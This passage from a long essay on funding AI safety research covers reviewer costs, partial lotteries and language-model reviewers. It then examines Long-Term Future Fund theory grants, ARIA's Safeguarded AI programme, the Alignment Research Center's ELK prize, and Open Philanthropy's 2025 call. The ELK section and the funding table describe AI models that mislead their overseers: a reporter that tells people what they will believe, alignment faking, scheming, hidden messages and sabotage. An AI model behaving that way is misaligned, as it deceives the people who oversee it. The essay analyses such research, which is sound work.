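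Paying reviewers costs less if the funder shortlists proposals first. Suppose three reviewers cost $3,000 per proposal in total. AISI had more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60, so reviewing every application would have cost at least $40,000 per grant, or at least 20% of the grant for a $200,000 project like the invented pair's. Reviewing only the 101 on its shortlist would have cost about $5,000 per grant, or about 2.5% for the same project.

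Reviewing only the shortlist takes less work, but it can't rescue a good project that someone rejected after reading 300 words. Reviewers probably agree more at that first stage, because the applications differ more in quality. Pairs of reviewers in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* agreed about whether to fund an application in 81–82% of cases for the weaker applications, but only 33–35% for the strongest. Part of this gap is expected, because two reviewers who both reject most proposals will often agree by chance. The gap is still another reason to spend most of the reviewing budget on proposals near the funding bar.

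### Drawing lots among good proposals

Several of these researchers favour a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among the rest. Pier and her co-authors recommended one, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison press summary. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could have reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among those at random. They noted that the Health Research Council of New Zealand already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

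The results of Fang and colleagues give an estimate of how many fewer productive projects such a lottery would fund than choosing by score. In their data, if NIH could fund only half of the grants with scores of 20 or better, choosing by score would fund 58% of the more productive half. With 100 proposals and 50 places, that would be 29 of the 50 most productive proposals, compared with an average of 25 under a lottery.

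So a lottery over that whole group would lose about 4 good projects in every 50 grants. If reviewers have already ranked the proposals, the lottery would discard useful information. It makes more sense if the funder also stops asking for precise rankings, because reviewers could spend the time saved on other proposals or their own research. The funder would also lose fewer good projects if it limited the lottery to proposals near the funding cutoff.

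Another advantage of a lottery in a small field is that an applicant's friends and former colleagues cannot influence the draw itself, though they may help her proposal qualify for it. However, a lottery would also give researchers a new reason to submit several versions of the same idea, since each would be another chance at funding. A funder could prevent this by adopting NSF's limit of one proposal per person at each deadline.

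Hits-based funders, which depend on rare successes, have more to lose from a lottery than NIH does, because a lottery would give a project with one enthusiastic reviewer and several sceptics the same chance as one that every reviewer considers decent. These funders should first take divisive projects out of the draw and find out why the reviewers disagree. They could then use the lottery for the rest.

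### Using language models as reviewers

AI models could provide many reviews at almost no cost, but these would be less useful than the same number of human reviews. If a funder asks one model to assess a proposal ten times, the errors will be very similar. If the correlation between errors is 0.9, the average of the ten reviews still has 91% of the error variance of a single review. Using models from several companies would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and the models may have been trained on much of the same text.

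A funder could test a model by comparing its scores for old proposals with the projects' results, but the model's training data may include those results, which would make its predictions look better than they are. A fairer test would use new proposals. The funder would record the model's scores, keep them from its grantmakers, and compare the scores and the grantmakers' own judgements with what the projects achieve two or three years later. The test would still be only as informative as its measure of success, since a model could become good at predicting citations without being able to identify which projects reduce risk.

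Applicants would also learn to write for the model. If many used the same model to improve their proposals, the funder would receive applications that the model rates highly, whatever the quality of the research. Confidentiality is also a problem in this field, because the company running the model may employ researchers who compete with the applicant.

Models are better suited to narrow questions whose answers a person can check. A grantmaker might ask whether anyone has already tried the proposed method, or whether the training examples for a probe include any unprompted deception. Linch Zhang had to find a scientist in a neighbouring field for this kind of check, which a model could do in minutes. The model could also give references, and the grantmaker would still decide whether the project was worth funding.

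## Funding theory by person, by programme and by prize

Reviewers can check little of a theory proposal in advance, so funders have used other ways to choose what to support. The Long-Term Future Fund paid theorists whom other researchers recommended. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, chose a plan for making AI safe and paid mathematicians to work on parts of it. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, published a problem and awarded prizes for the best answers.

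### Theorists with good references

In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave John Wentworth $30,000 to develop a theory of abstraction, which would explain how a short description of a complicated system can keep the information that matters. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, did not mention any result that Wentworth had to deliver. He relied on recommendations from alignment researchers, some of whom had heard Wentworth's ideas at a MIRI summer programme. He also cited Wentworth's many posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had responded favourably.

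Daniel Demski received the same amount in that round for research on agent foundations. He too had attended MIRI's summer programmes and had good references, but he also had a rough draft of a paper. The draft starts with an agent's preferences over its actions in each possible world and tries to derive probabilities and utilities that would explain them, using fewer assumptions than the standard theory. A reader could at least check later whether the proof worked.

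The fund's $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy a year later depended even more on other people's opinions. Kosoy wanted to build a mathematical theory of advanced AI from learning theory, the study of what a system can learn from data and how quickly. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Habryka admits that he did not fully understand her research agenda. Almost all the researchers he consulted thought it worth pursuing, though not all thought it the most promising approach. He was still more excited about this grant than any other in that round. He knew some of her other work and had read her detailed criticisms of other researchers' papers.

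Public writing of this kind is useful evidence because anyone can criticise it and a funder can see how the writer replies. References are harder to interpret when they come from a small group. Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) describes grants to two other theorists, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Alexander Siegenfeld. The fund manager responsible praised both for thinking clearly. MIRI had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, and one of its researchers had recommended Siegenfeld. The manager disclosed that Siegenfeld was an old friend. MIRI's researchers were also going to comment on both men's work later. If MIRI was wrong about which problems matter, this arrangement would not have revealed the mistake, because the same people influenced both the choice of grantees and the assessment of their work.

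A funder can also back a theorist while doubting the theory. Earlier in 2019, Habryka had recommended a grant to a doctoral student who was trying to define how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka thought such measures were very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He supported the student because he admired how the student worked and because researchers he trusted were more optimistic about the topic.

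### Small first grants and what followed

A small first grant limits the money lost if a grantmaker misjudges someone. Habryka hoped the fund could support new projects until they had achieved enough for larger funders to evaluate them more easily. Kosoy's later career fits this plan. She went on to lead one of ARIA's theory projects, and ALTER (2026), the Israeli non-profit that employs her, reports that government and Open Philanthropy money will support her and her team until about the end of 2027. Her profile page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, lists two new papers from 2025. One of them, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, is on the *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, so specialists outside alignment have judged it worth presenting.

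Wentworth's topic has grown into a small research area called natural abstractions, the study of how a system learns its concepts and when people can translate one system's concepts into another's. It is unclear whether Demski finished his paper. These three well-documented cases cannot show how often such grants succeed, and many others are harder to follow. The fund made public reports optional in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees whose grants totalled $1.41 million asked for no public report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023).

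A funder can look more closely at a researcher's work when deciding whether to renew a grant. When Habryka first supported Tegan McCaslin's research on AI forecasting in 2019, he had read only a little of her work. He said he would want to spend much more time on it before paying for more solo research. The fund renewed her grant that November with $40,000. By then Habryka had seen drafts of two pieces of work and thought them promising, but he again cited testimonials from people he trusted.

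Theorists' own reports may also give funders little evidence of progress. In *Understanding Trust project update*, a theorist explains what he did with his 2025 funding, mainly because Manifund had asked for an update. He had taught four people, two of whom became co-authors of a paper he had drafted the year before, so he counts the paper as both an input to the project and an output. A proposal on Manifund for research related to Kosoy's lists its goals as hiring a researcher, training them and writing new papers together. A funder could easily check whether all three goals had been met without learning whether the theory had advanced.

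### One plan and many mathematicians

ARIA gives a programme director money and wide freedom to pursue a thesis, meaning an argued plan for a technical breakthrough. David Dalrymple wrote the thesis for a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals in mathematical theory, sets out the intended steps:

- People and AI systems describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, for example a power grid. Because they are unsure how it behaves, they describe a whole class of possible models.
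- They specify what would count as harm and how large a risk society will accept.
- An AI system that controls the grid comes with a proof that it keeps within this limit, and a separate program checks the proof.

The proof has to establish that, for every model M in the class,

P(harm, according to M) ≤ ε

where ε is the accepted risk. The guarantee is only as good as the class of models. If the real grid behaves in a way that none of them describes, the proof can be correct and the grid can still fail.

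ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the total budget as £59 million. The table shows how ARIA originally divided the work and what became of each part.

| Technical area in 2024 | Money announced | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: languages for writing models, safety requirements and proofs | Up to £3.5 million for the first year, about £1.9 million for a second | Part of an enlarged tooling area |
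| Software and user interfaces for that theory | £14.2 million | Part of the same tooling area |
| Machine learning: AI systems that build models and search for proofs | £18 million | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials | No separate figure in the theory call | Now mainly cybersecurity |

The figure for software and interfaces comes from *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants. According to the notice, ARIA would decide after 12 months whether each project should continue.

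For theory work, ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, which works out to roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each in the first year. Each proposal had to address a problem that ARIA's plan might well depend on, not the whole plan. Applicants had to define the problem with formal criteria precise enough for a computer to check in principle, compare two or three approaches, and explain how the project differed from what they would do without ARIA.

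Success could mean proving three stated properties of a mathematical construction. Applicants had to say how long this would take if the answer was positive, but not when they would give up, so a project could run out of time without anyone knowing whether the claim was false or just hard to prove. ARIA accepted that theorists might find they had chosen the wrong problem, and let them change course after discussing it with the programme director.

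Reviewers judged each proposal on whether it was worth attempting, different from other work, well defined and responsible, and on the team's skill and motivation. Applicants from abroad also had to show a benefit to the UK. ARIA did not require proposals to do well on every criterion. Outside experts gave advice, but the programme director recommended a portfolio and had to justify it internally. Applicants got a decision about six weeks after the deadline.

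ARIA then planned to survey its theorists confidentially twice a year about whether they used one another's results, how well they collaborated, and whether anyone outside the programme was interested. It described these measures as a rough estimate of each project's Shapley value, meaning its fair share of the credit for the programme. The survey is a sensible way to find mathematics that nobody uses, but theorists who all accepted the same mistaken plan could still score one another highly.

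ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of which have closed. At least nine of the 22 have titles that mention category theory (a very general mathematics of how structures fit together) or one of its tools. Kosoy's project is one of the closed projects, but ARIA gives no reason, and a project could close simply because its first contract had ended.

### ARIA changes the plan

ARIA planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to one non-profit organisation, but abandoned the competition after paying for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The proposals were due on 1 October 2025, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025).

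In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that several AI models in a row had been more capable than he expected, and that commercial developers would probably soon produce most of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and one asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple agreed that they should, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

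Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she gives a second reason for changing course. The original plan was meant to help build an international consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only with mathematical safety guarantees, and she now thinks such a consensus is unlikely to come in time. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with software that is harder to attack. In September 2026 ARIA opened a call for security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will try to break.

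A committee would probably have taken longer to cancel an £18 million competition, and the decision looks right if Dalrymple's forecast was right. But five teams can spend months on proposals and lose the opportunity because one person has changed his mind.

The programme's purpose changed, but ARIA said that the contracts, funding and objectives of its tooling projects would stay the same. The mathematics is general enough for both purposes. A theorist could therefore have met all her targets in 2025 without providing any evidence on whether the original route to safe AI was realistic.

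Ammann also says that the programme's gains from AI systems will depend on how aligned and reliable they are, and that ARIA must keep checking the assumption that the most advanced AI systems will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. Checked proofs reduce the need to trust an AI system, but people still have to trust the models and safety requirements that the proofs are about.

### A prize for eliciting latent knowledge

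In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, an AI model, the predictor, learns to predict what a security camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and blocks the camera with a screen that shows the undisturbed room. The predictor's internal activity may represent that the diamond is gone, although the predicted video looks normal. The predictor's owners want to train a second model, the reporter, to read that activity and answer truthfully when they ask whether the diamond is still there.

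The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One reports what the predictor has worked out, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people. The owners cannot find out which one they have by asking it. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates, a model that tells people what they are likely to believe will also claim to be honest. The invented pair's deception probes have a similar weakness.

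Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's staff then looked for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the training would still produce the wrong reporter. They had already published a list of counterexamples. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on the list and the staff needed a new one to defeat it, so an entry could win without solving the problem. The top prize was $50,000.

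Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. When the room looks the same with and without the diamond, only the translator gives different answers in the two cases. But a reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video. The list already covered this trick, so the best of these entries received only $1,000.

Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, used a different property. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. Events in the room hardly change between the last attempt the camera catches and the first it misses, so the translator's answers should hardly change either. The other reporter would suddenly switch from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe. Trainers could therefore penalise sudden changes in the answers when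 the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly.

The counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a stored sentence but reverses its meaning. For this predictor, an honest reporter would also change its answers suddenly, and the penalty could favour the wrong reporter.

The contest attracted 197 proposals. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. The organisers found some new ideas and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered. They acknowledged that they made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign that an idea lacked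 value.

The contest probably did more to find people than to solve the problem. One of its main purposes was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and the organisers paid even for good ideas they had already had themselves. In a later announcement, the Alignment Research Center described a different question as central to its approach, namely how to formalise the presumption of independence, which roughly means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. None of the main families of prizewinning entries was about this question.

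### What the judge needs to know, and who is left out

A grantmaker who funds theorists on their references does not need to understand the theory, but has to know whose opinion to trust. This approach suits people without a university post or a fixed plan, and disadvantages anyone who has not written on the forums or met the researchers the grantmaker relies on. Grantmakers who use it typically go wrong by assuming that an impressive thinker's line of research must be useful.

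ARIA's director had to get the plan right, because a mistake in it would affect every project. Even a sound plan can fail if it needs many separate results. If five are essential and each has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all five is 33%. ARIA could reduce this risk by funding different approaches to the same problem. It accepted individuals and companies as well as universities, but it was unlikely to fund approaches that fit badly with a probabilistic or causal view of the world.

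ARIA also offered smaller grants of up to £500,000 for about ten projects outside the main programme, according to its *Mathematics for Safe AI funding call*. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, says these could include constructive criticism of the programme's main assumptions. Funding such criticism is a good use of a small part of a budget, since one convincing objection could save far more than the grant costs. But Dalrymple also oversaw these grants, so a critic would have needed his support.

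Prize judges see the work before they pay for it. An unknown entrant can win, and one winner in the first round chose to remain anonymous. But the judges must be able to find the flaw in each entry. Somebody must also have already stated the problem well, so a theorist whose main talent is asking new questions has nothing to submit.

Entrants also bear the financial risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, they would have won $15,000 if he had not been ineligible as a member of the center's board. If the average entry took 25 hours, the contest paid an average of about $56 an hour, but 72% of the entries earned nothing. One potential entrant, commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, worried about spending a lot of time and then finding the contest closed.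 A researcher with a salary can take this risk more easily than one who needs the money for rent.

### Signs of progress in theory

Supporters of theory argue that a funder can judge it before it has any practical use. They point to signs of progress such as replacing a vague question with a precise one, proving a result, or showing that a popular approach cannot work. Critics usually object that funders who rely on these signs will reward elegant mathematics whether or not it bears on AI risk.

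A sharper definition is valuable because it lets people discover that they are wrong. In his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Will Petillo notes that anyone can join a discussion of whether an AI system has goals, but that such imprecise questions are intractable. But a precise definition can still leave out what matters. The doctoral student whom Habryka supported had a formal definition of an AI system's impact, and researchers who understood it still disagreed about whether it would help.

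A proof is good evidence of a researcher's ability, but the reviews of MIRI's papers showed that good mathematics may be irrelevant to safety. Suppose a funder thinks a theory has a 30% chance of being relevant to AI risk. If 60% of relevant theories and 50% of irrelevant ones lead to a publishable theorem within two years, a theorem should raise the funder's estimate only to 34%. Evidence that appears for 40% of relevant theories but only 10% of irrelevant ones would raise it to 63%.

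The objection is weaker against refuted approaches, at least when the test resembles the failure people fear. Each counterexample in the contest described a case where a reporter would give false answers that people could not detect, and a strategy that allowed this failed even if it was elegant. But the Alignment Research Center looked for strategies with no conceivable counterexample, and said that the situations it imagined might never come up in practice. A funder that applied the same standard to every proposal would reject some methods that would work on real systems. A refutation is also worth little if everyone working on the problem already knew it, as with many of the contest's entries.

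Some theorists can offer a more direct test. Wentworth, for example, planned to develop his theory by checking it against real systems. If a theory of abstraction correctly predicts which concepts separately trained networks will share, the funder learns something about AI as well as about the theorist. Not every theory can be tested this way so early, and requiring such a test would exclude some of the most basic research. Open Philanthropy's higher bar for conceptual work in 2025 also risks excluding such research.

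Where no such test is possible, a funder can ask the theorist to list what must be true about future AI systems for the theory to matter. ARIA's programme depended on expectations about how fast AI would improve and whether governments would agree on safety rules, and within two years it had evidence against both expectations. A grantmaker who cannot follow the mathematics can still check assumptions like these each time the grant is up for renewal.

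## The 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Unlike ARIA, which had backed a single plan, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its 2025 call for technical proposals and told applicants which ones it preferred. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if it received enough good applications. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing time to a new research organisation.

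Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites. It set a high bar for three others and encouraged applicants to choose a different area if they could.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 5 | Inputs that lead a model to pursue forbidden goals; tests of whether people would catch a model attempting sabotage; backdoors and other stress tests; alternatives to adversarial training | None |
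| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Models that pretend to be aligned during training; hidden messages in models' written reasoning | None |
| Model transparency | 7 | Practical uses of a model's internal activity | More transparent model designs |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour | None |
| Other approaches | 2 | None | Conceptual clarity about AI risk; new approaches to aligning superintelligence |

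Open Philanthropy said that its list of research areas leaned towards those its grant evaluators knew, and was not a list of the objectively most important ones.

Open Philanthropy's high bar for new approaches to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is surprising given its aims. It wanted safety techniques for AI agents roughly as capable as people, and also techniques that would keep working far beyond that level. It thought the second aim required fundamental research towards a principled theory of how AI systems behave. Yet most of its favourites involve experiments on current language models. The two positions are compatible if Open Philanthropy wanted new approaches but expected few good proposals for them.

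### One empirical area and one theoretical area

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, lists conditions that proposals must meet, features that count in their favour, and example projects. One of its favourite research areas is alternatives to adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives because it thought this method generalised poorly in language models and made them less capable.

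Eligible projects had to improve the worst behaviour of a single model. A filter or a second model that catches bad outputs did not count, because it will have its own flaws that an attacker or the first model might exploit. The invented pair's deception probes would therefore be ineligible. Open Philanthropy preferred projects aimed at competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a harmful goal, to projects aimed at mistakes, which it expected to become rarer as models improved. It also preferred methods that do not require finding the harmful inputs first, because a thorough search for them may become impossible.

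One suggested project was a model that never helps anyone make a bomb. Another was to test whether existing methods withstand new kinds of attack. A third would improve latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Current versions consider only small changes δ to a known activation vector:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This allows equally large changes in every direction, although real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Open Philanthropy suggested replacing the ball with an ellipsoid, which one could write as

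Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ≤ ε²

where σᵢ measures how much real activations vary in direction i. Suppose they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A ball of radius 1 covers only a tenth of the usual variation in the first direction, but in the second it allows changes ten times larger than usual, which may correspond to no real input. A reviewer can check whether a team that proposes this understands the problem, and the team can measure whether the new search finds more harmful behaviour.

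The theoretical area was the study of inductive biases, which are a training method's tendencies to produce one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. In the Alignment Research Center's contest, an honest and a dishonest reporter could do equally well in training, so a method's inductive bias would determine which it produced. Open Philanthropy wanted theory that explains why models generalise well or badly, how their internal structure develops during training, and how likely scheming is to arise. A scheming model behaves well for now so that it can pursue other goals later.

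Like every project under the call, a theory project had to study language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. An experimenter can meet this condition by testing a language model, but a theorist who wants to prove that a small, simplified network learns the honest solution has to argue that the proof is relevant to much larger networks. The reviewer has to judge that argument before the proof exists.

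Open Philanthropy's favourites included the other area in this group but not this one. The other area aims to estimate the probability of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure. If a model misbehaves once in 10 million uses, a million random tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing. Researchers can check an estimation method on less rare behaviour, where they can also count failures directly, which is a clearer test than most theories about how training works allow.

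### From 300 words to a decision

The invented pair could submit their probes in two areas. One of Open Philanthropy's favourites, on practical uses of a model's internal activity, included probing. The more obvious area, activation monitoring, covers tests of how useful probes are for watching language models, but was not a favourite. In the favoured area, Open Philanthropy noted that researchers had found few cases where looking inside a model worked better than studying it from outside. The pair already plan to compare their probes with a second model that reads only the text, so they should centre their 300-word EOI on this comparison. This would make the funder more eager to pay for the same research.

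Some applicants received the reply "revise and resubmit" instead of an invitation or a refusal. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, and these applicants had until 15 July to send a new version. The extra step is useful because a badly written 300-word description can easily make a good project look bad.

Suppose the pair apply on the last day, hear back after two weeks, spend two weeks revising, and receive an invitation two weeks later, in late May. If they send the full proposal within the six weeks Open Philanthropy recommended and the decision takes two months, they could expect an answer in early September, almost five months after they first applied. Open Philanthropy also warned that it would reply to EOIs more slowly than normal after April.

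Late applicants also faced a higher standard. Open Philanthropy had dropped its July deadline for full proposals to spread out the work, but said it would accept fewer of them as its staff moved to other projects, so a proposal good enough in June might have been rejected in September.

The full proposal and a short video call would usually be enough for a small grant, but the funder wanted to discuss its main concerns with applicants for larger ones. The funder also limited overheads to 10% of direct costs, so if the pair worked at a university, at most about $18,000 of their $200,000 could go towards the university's general expenses.

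It is unclear how many people applied or how many grants resulted. Partly to gauge demand, Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept the money, so the number of expressions of interest would overstate that demand. *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 AI grants by the funder in 2025, but that figure covers all its AI work. If the funder distributed the planned $40 million that year, the call accounted for about a quarter of the technical team's grant spending.

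### The theory of impact as a chain of probabilities

Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask how their research addressed the dangers described in the call. In a separate call for AI governance proposals, it made this an explicit criterion, asking for a plausible strategy for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe and activities that the strategy justified. When reading expressions of interest, it looked mainly at this criterion, the applicant's track record and their strategic judgement. It left costs and possible harms mostly for the full proposal.

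For research, the call also suggested asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. An experiment has little value to a funder who would do the same thing whatever the result.

The pair's theory of impact has three steps. The probes have to work on the models they study, carry over to frontier models (the most capable ones), and persuade a developer to use them. A reviewer might put the chances at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3:

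P(impact) = P(works) × P(carries over, if it works) × P(adopted, if it works and carries over)

= 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045

The chain is more useful to the reviewer than the exact figure because it shows her where she and the applicants disagree. If they think a developer is 80% likely to adopt the probes and she thinks 30%, she knows to ask them about adoption. They might have a letter from a company that wants to try the probes. If that raises her estimate from 30% to 60%, the overall chance doubles to 9%. A better training set that raises the first step from 30% to 40% would bring the overall chance only to 6%.

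She can also use the chain to divide the grant into stages. Suppose the first $50,000 is enough to test whether the probes work, and the funder pays the other $150,000 only if they do. The expected cost falls from $200,000 to $95,000 while the chance of impact stays at 4.5%, so the expected cost per success falls from about $4.4 million to $2.1 million.

But the product can be badly wrong if the steps depend on one another and the reviewer estimates each one separately. Suppose there is an even chance that language models represent deception in one consistent way. If they do, probes are easier to build, more likely to carry over, and cheap and reliable enough that a developer would want them.

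| | Works | Carries over | Adopted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| No consistent representation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.101 |

The averages for the individual steps are the same as before, but the chance that all three succeed is 10%, more than twice the product of those averages. The reviewer can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. Doing so may also lower her estimate. If the probes work only when they slow the model down a lot, a developer is less likely to adopt probes that work.

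The number of steps also affects the answer. The pair's chain omits the step in which somebody acts on a probe's alarm. If that step has a 50% chance, the total falls to about 2%. A critic can also include too many steps. Dividing a plan into ten steps and giving each a 70% chance produces a total below 3%, although no single step looks unlikely. Small errors also multiply. If each of the pair's three probabilities could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true product could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

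The product also covers only one way in which the project could matter. The pair might show that such probes are unreliable and stop a developer from depending on them, or their probes might give a developer false confidence in a dangerous model. Suppose adoption would do 100 units of good, the warning has a 30% chance of doing 10, and false confidence has a 3% chance of doing 50 units of harm. The expected value is

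0.045 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.03 × 50 = 6

instead of 4.5. This correction can be much larger for conceptual research, which rarely produces anything for a developer to adopt. An essay that persuades funders to stop supporting a useless line of work may do a lot of good, but its value on the pair's chain would be zero.

The chain is therefore useful mainly for finding weak steps and deciding what to test first. It is a poor way to rank an interpretability project at 4.5% against a theory project at 3%, because the uncertainty in both figures is much larger than the difference between them.

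### From choosing applications to recruiting founders

The technical call closed at its deadline, but Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed the governance call on 25 January 2026 to free staff for active grantmaking. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post by the head of its AI governance team, describes the procedure:

- Staff decide what kind of organisation is missing and what it should do.
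- They search for someone able to lead it.
- They persuade that person to take the money, and reshape the project around the founder's strengths and views.

According to the post, many of the gaps resulted from a lack of promising applications. The missing projects included tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty, and better systems for reporting AI incidents. A funder can't fill these gaps by scoring applications better if nobody suitable applies to run the projects.

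Calls for proposals also take staff time before anyone applies. According to MATS, writing one section usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outsiders. But active grantmaking, such as planning an organisation and finding its founder, takes far more time per grant. Suppose this takes a grantmaker 250 hours, while examining an application takes her 20. If she is short of time but not money, then to justify the time, the new organisation has to do at least 12.5 times as much good as the average grant she could have made from applications.

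The change also reversed the funder's attitude to new organisations. In 2025 the funder set a higher bar for applicants who wanted to start one, and its governance call generally discouraged new organisations with broad aims. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious AI safety projects, and suggested that many employees of leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own organisations. The main difference between a recruited founder and an applicant is that the funder has already decided the recruited founder's work is needed.

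A grantmaker who planned an organisation and persuaded someone to leave a job for it will find it hard to conclude a year later that the idea was bad. A colleague who had no part in creating the organisation could instead decide whether to renew its grant.

### How scarce are grantmakers?

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, advertised for grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion for AI grants that year, with more coming from dozens of other donors Coefficient Giving was advising. He thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million, that would otherwise usually go unspent.

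Marcus Abramovitch replied that, by his rough estimate, 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. Many of those workers were at companies or government bodies and needed no grant, so he thought the grantmakers should be able to cope. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number of people who could join the field with funding was more relevant. Abramovitch was not convinced, because he thought plentiful money could equally mean that some grantmakers should leave to do safety work themselves.

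Grantmakers who only renewed grants to existing groups might easily handle 28 people each, but recruiting founders takes time even when the field is small. His ratio therefore does not settle the matter, though it does show that the shortage depends heavily on the decision to do active grantmaking.

Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate proposals less thoroughly instead of hiring more staff. Suppose its staff have 400 hours and half of all proposals are good. A thorough review takes 40 hours and stops 80% of the bad ones, while a quick review takes 10 hours and stops half of them. Both approve every good proposal. If a good project does 1 unit of good and a bad one does 1 unit of harm, thorough reviews produce a net 4 units of good and quick ones produce 10. If a bad project does 2 units of harm, the totals are 3 and 0.

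Quick reviews are better when the main harm from a bad grant is wasted money, provided there are enough applications to read. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said in June that funders in the field were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

Some of the angriest comments were about hiring. Muehlhauser had said that Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because too few people had applied. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* later posted what they said was the rejection email, which gave the number of applications as over 1,500. Both statements can be true if few applicants were suitable. Muehlhauser said the funder kept a high bar partly because managers had little time to supervise new staff. Critics replied that it should then hire more managers or accept slightly weaker candidates. They have a point, because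 if an empty post really leaves $30 million unused for a year, a slightly weaker grantmaker would be worse than no hire only if they made quite bad grants or took up a great deal of a manager's time.

The funder's later spending suggests that the limit was less rigid than the advertisement implied. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It did this partly by simplifying approvals and making much larger grants. But a few very large grants do not help a small group waiting for a renewal, and they do not create the organisations that Muehlhauser thought were missing.

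His case therefore depends mainly on whether active grantmaking works. He reported strong success, often with founders from outside the staff's own networks, but did not list the organisations or their results. One sceptical commenter wanted much more evidence before taking such a job, because building a field is usually hard. Someone with experience of supporting new projects thought that founding one organisation yourself is generally more effective than getting others to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and the best people are often already busy with something just as good.

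Coefficient Giving could answer them by publishing, for each gap it tried to fill, the staff hours spent, whether it found a founder, and what the founder's organisation had achieved two years later. The list would have to include searches it abandoned.

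## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. AISI began its 2025 list of research topics with theory, whereas Open Philanthropy mostly preferred experiments. The first three topics were information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, and economic and game theory, according to My Research Connect's notice for applicants, *AISI Alignment Project*.

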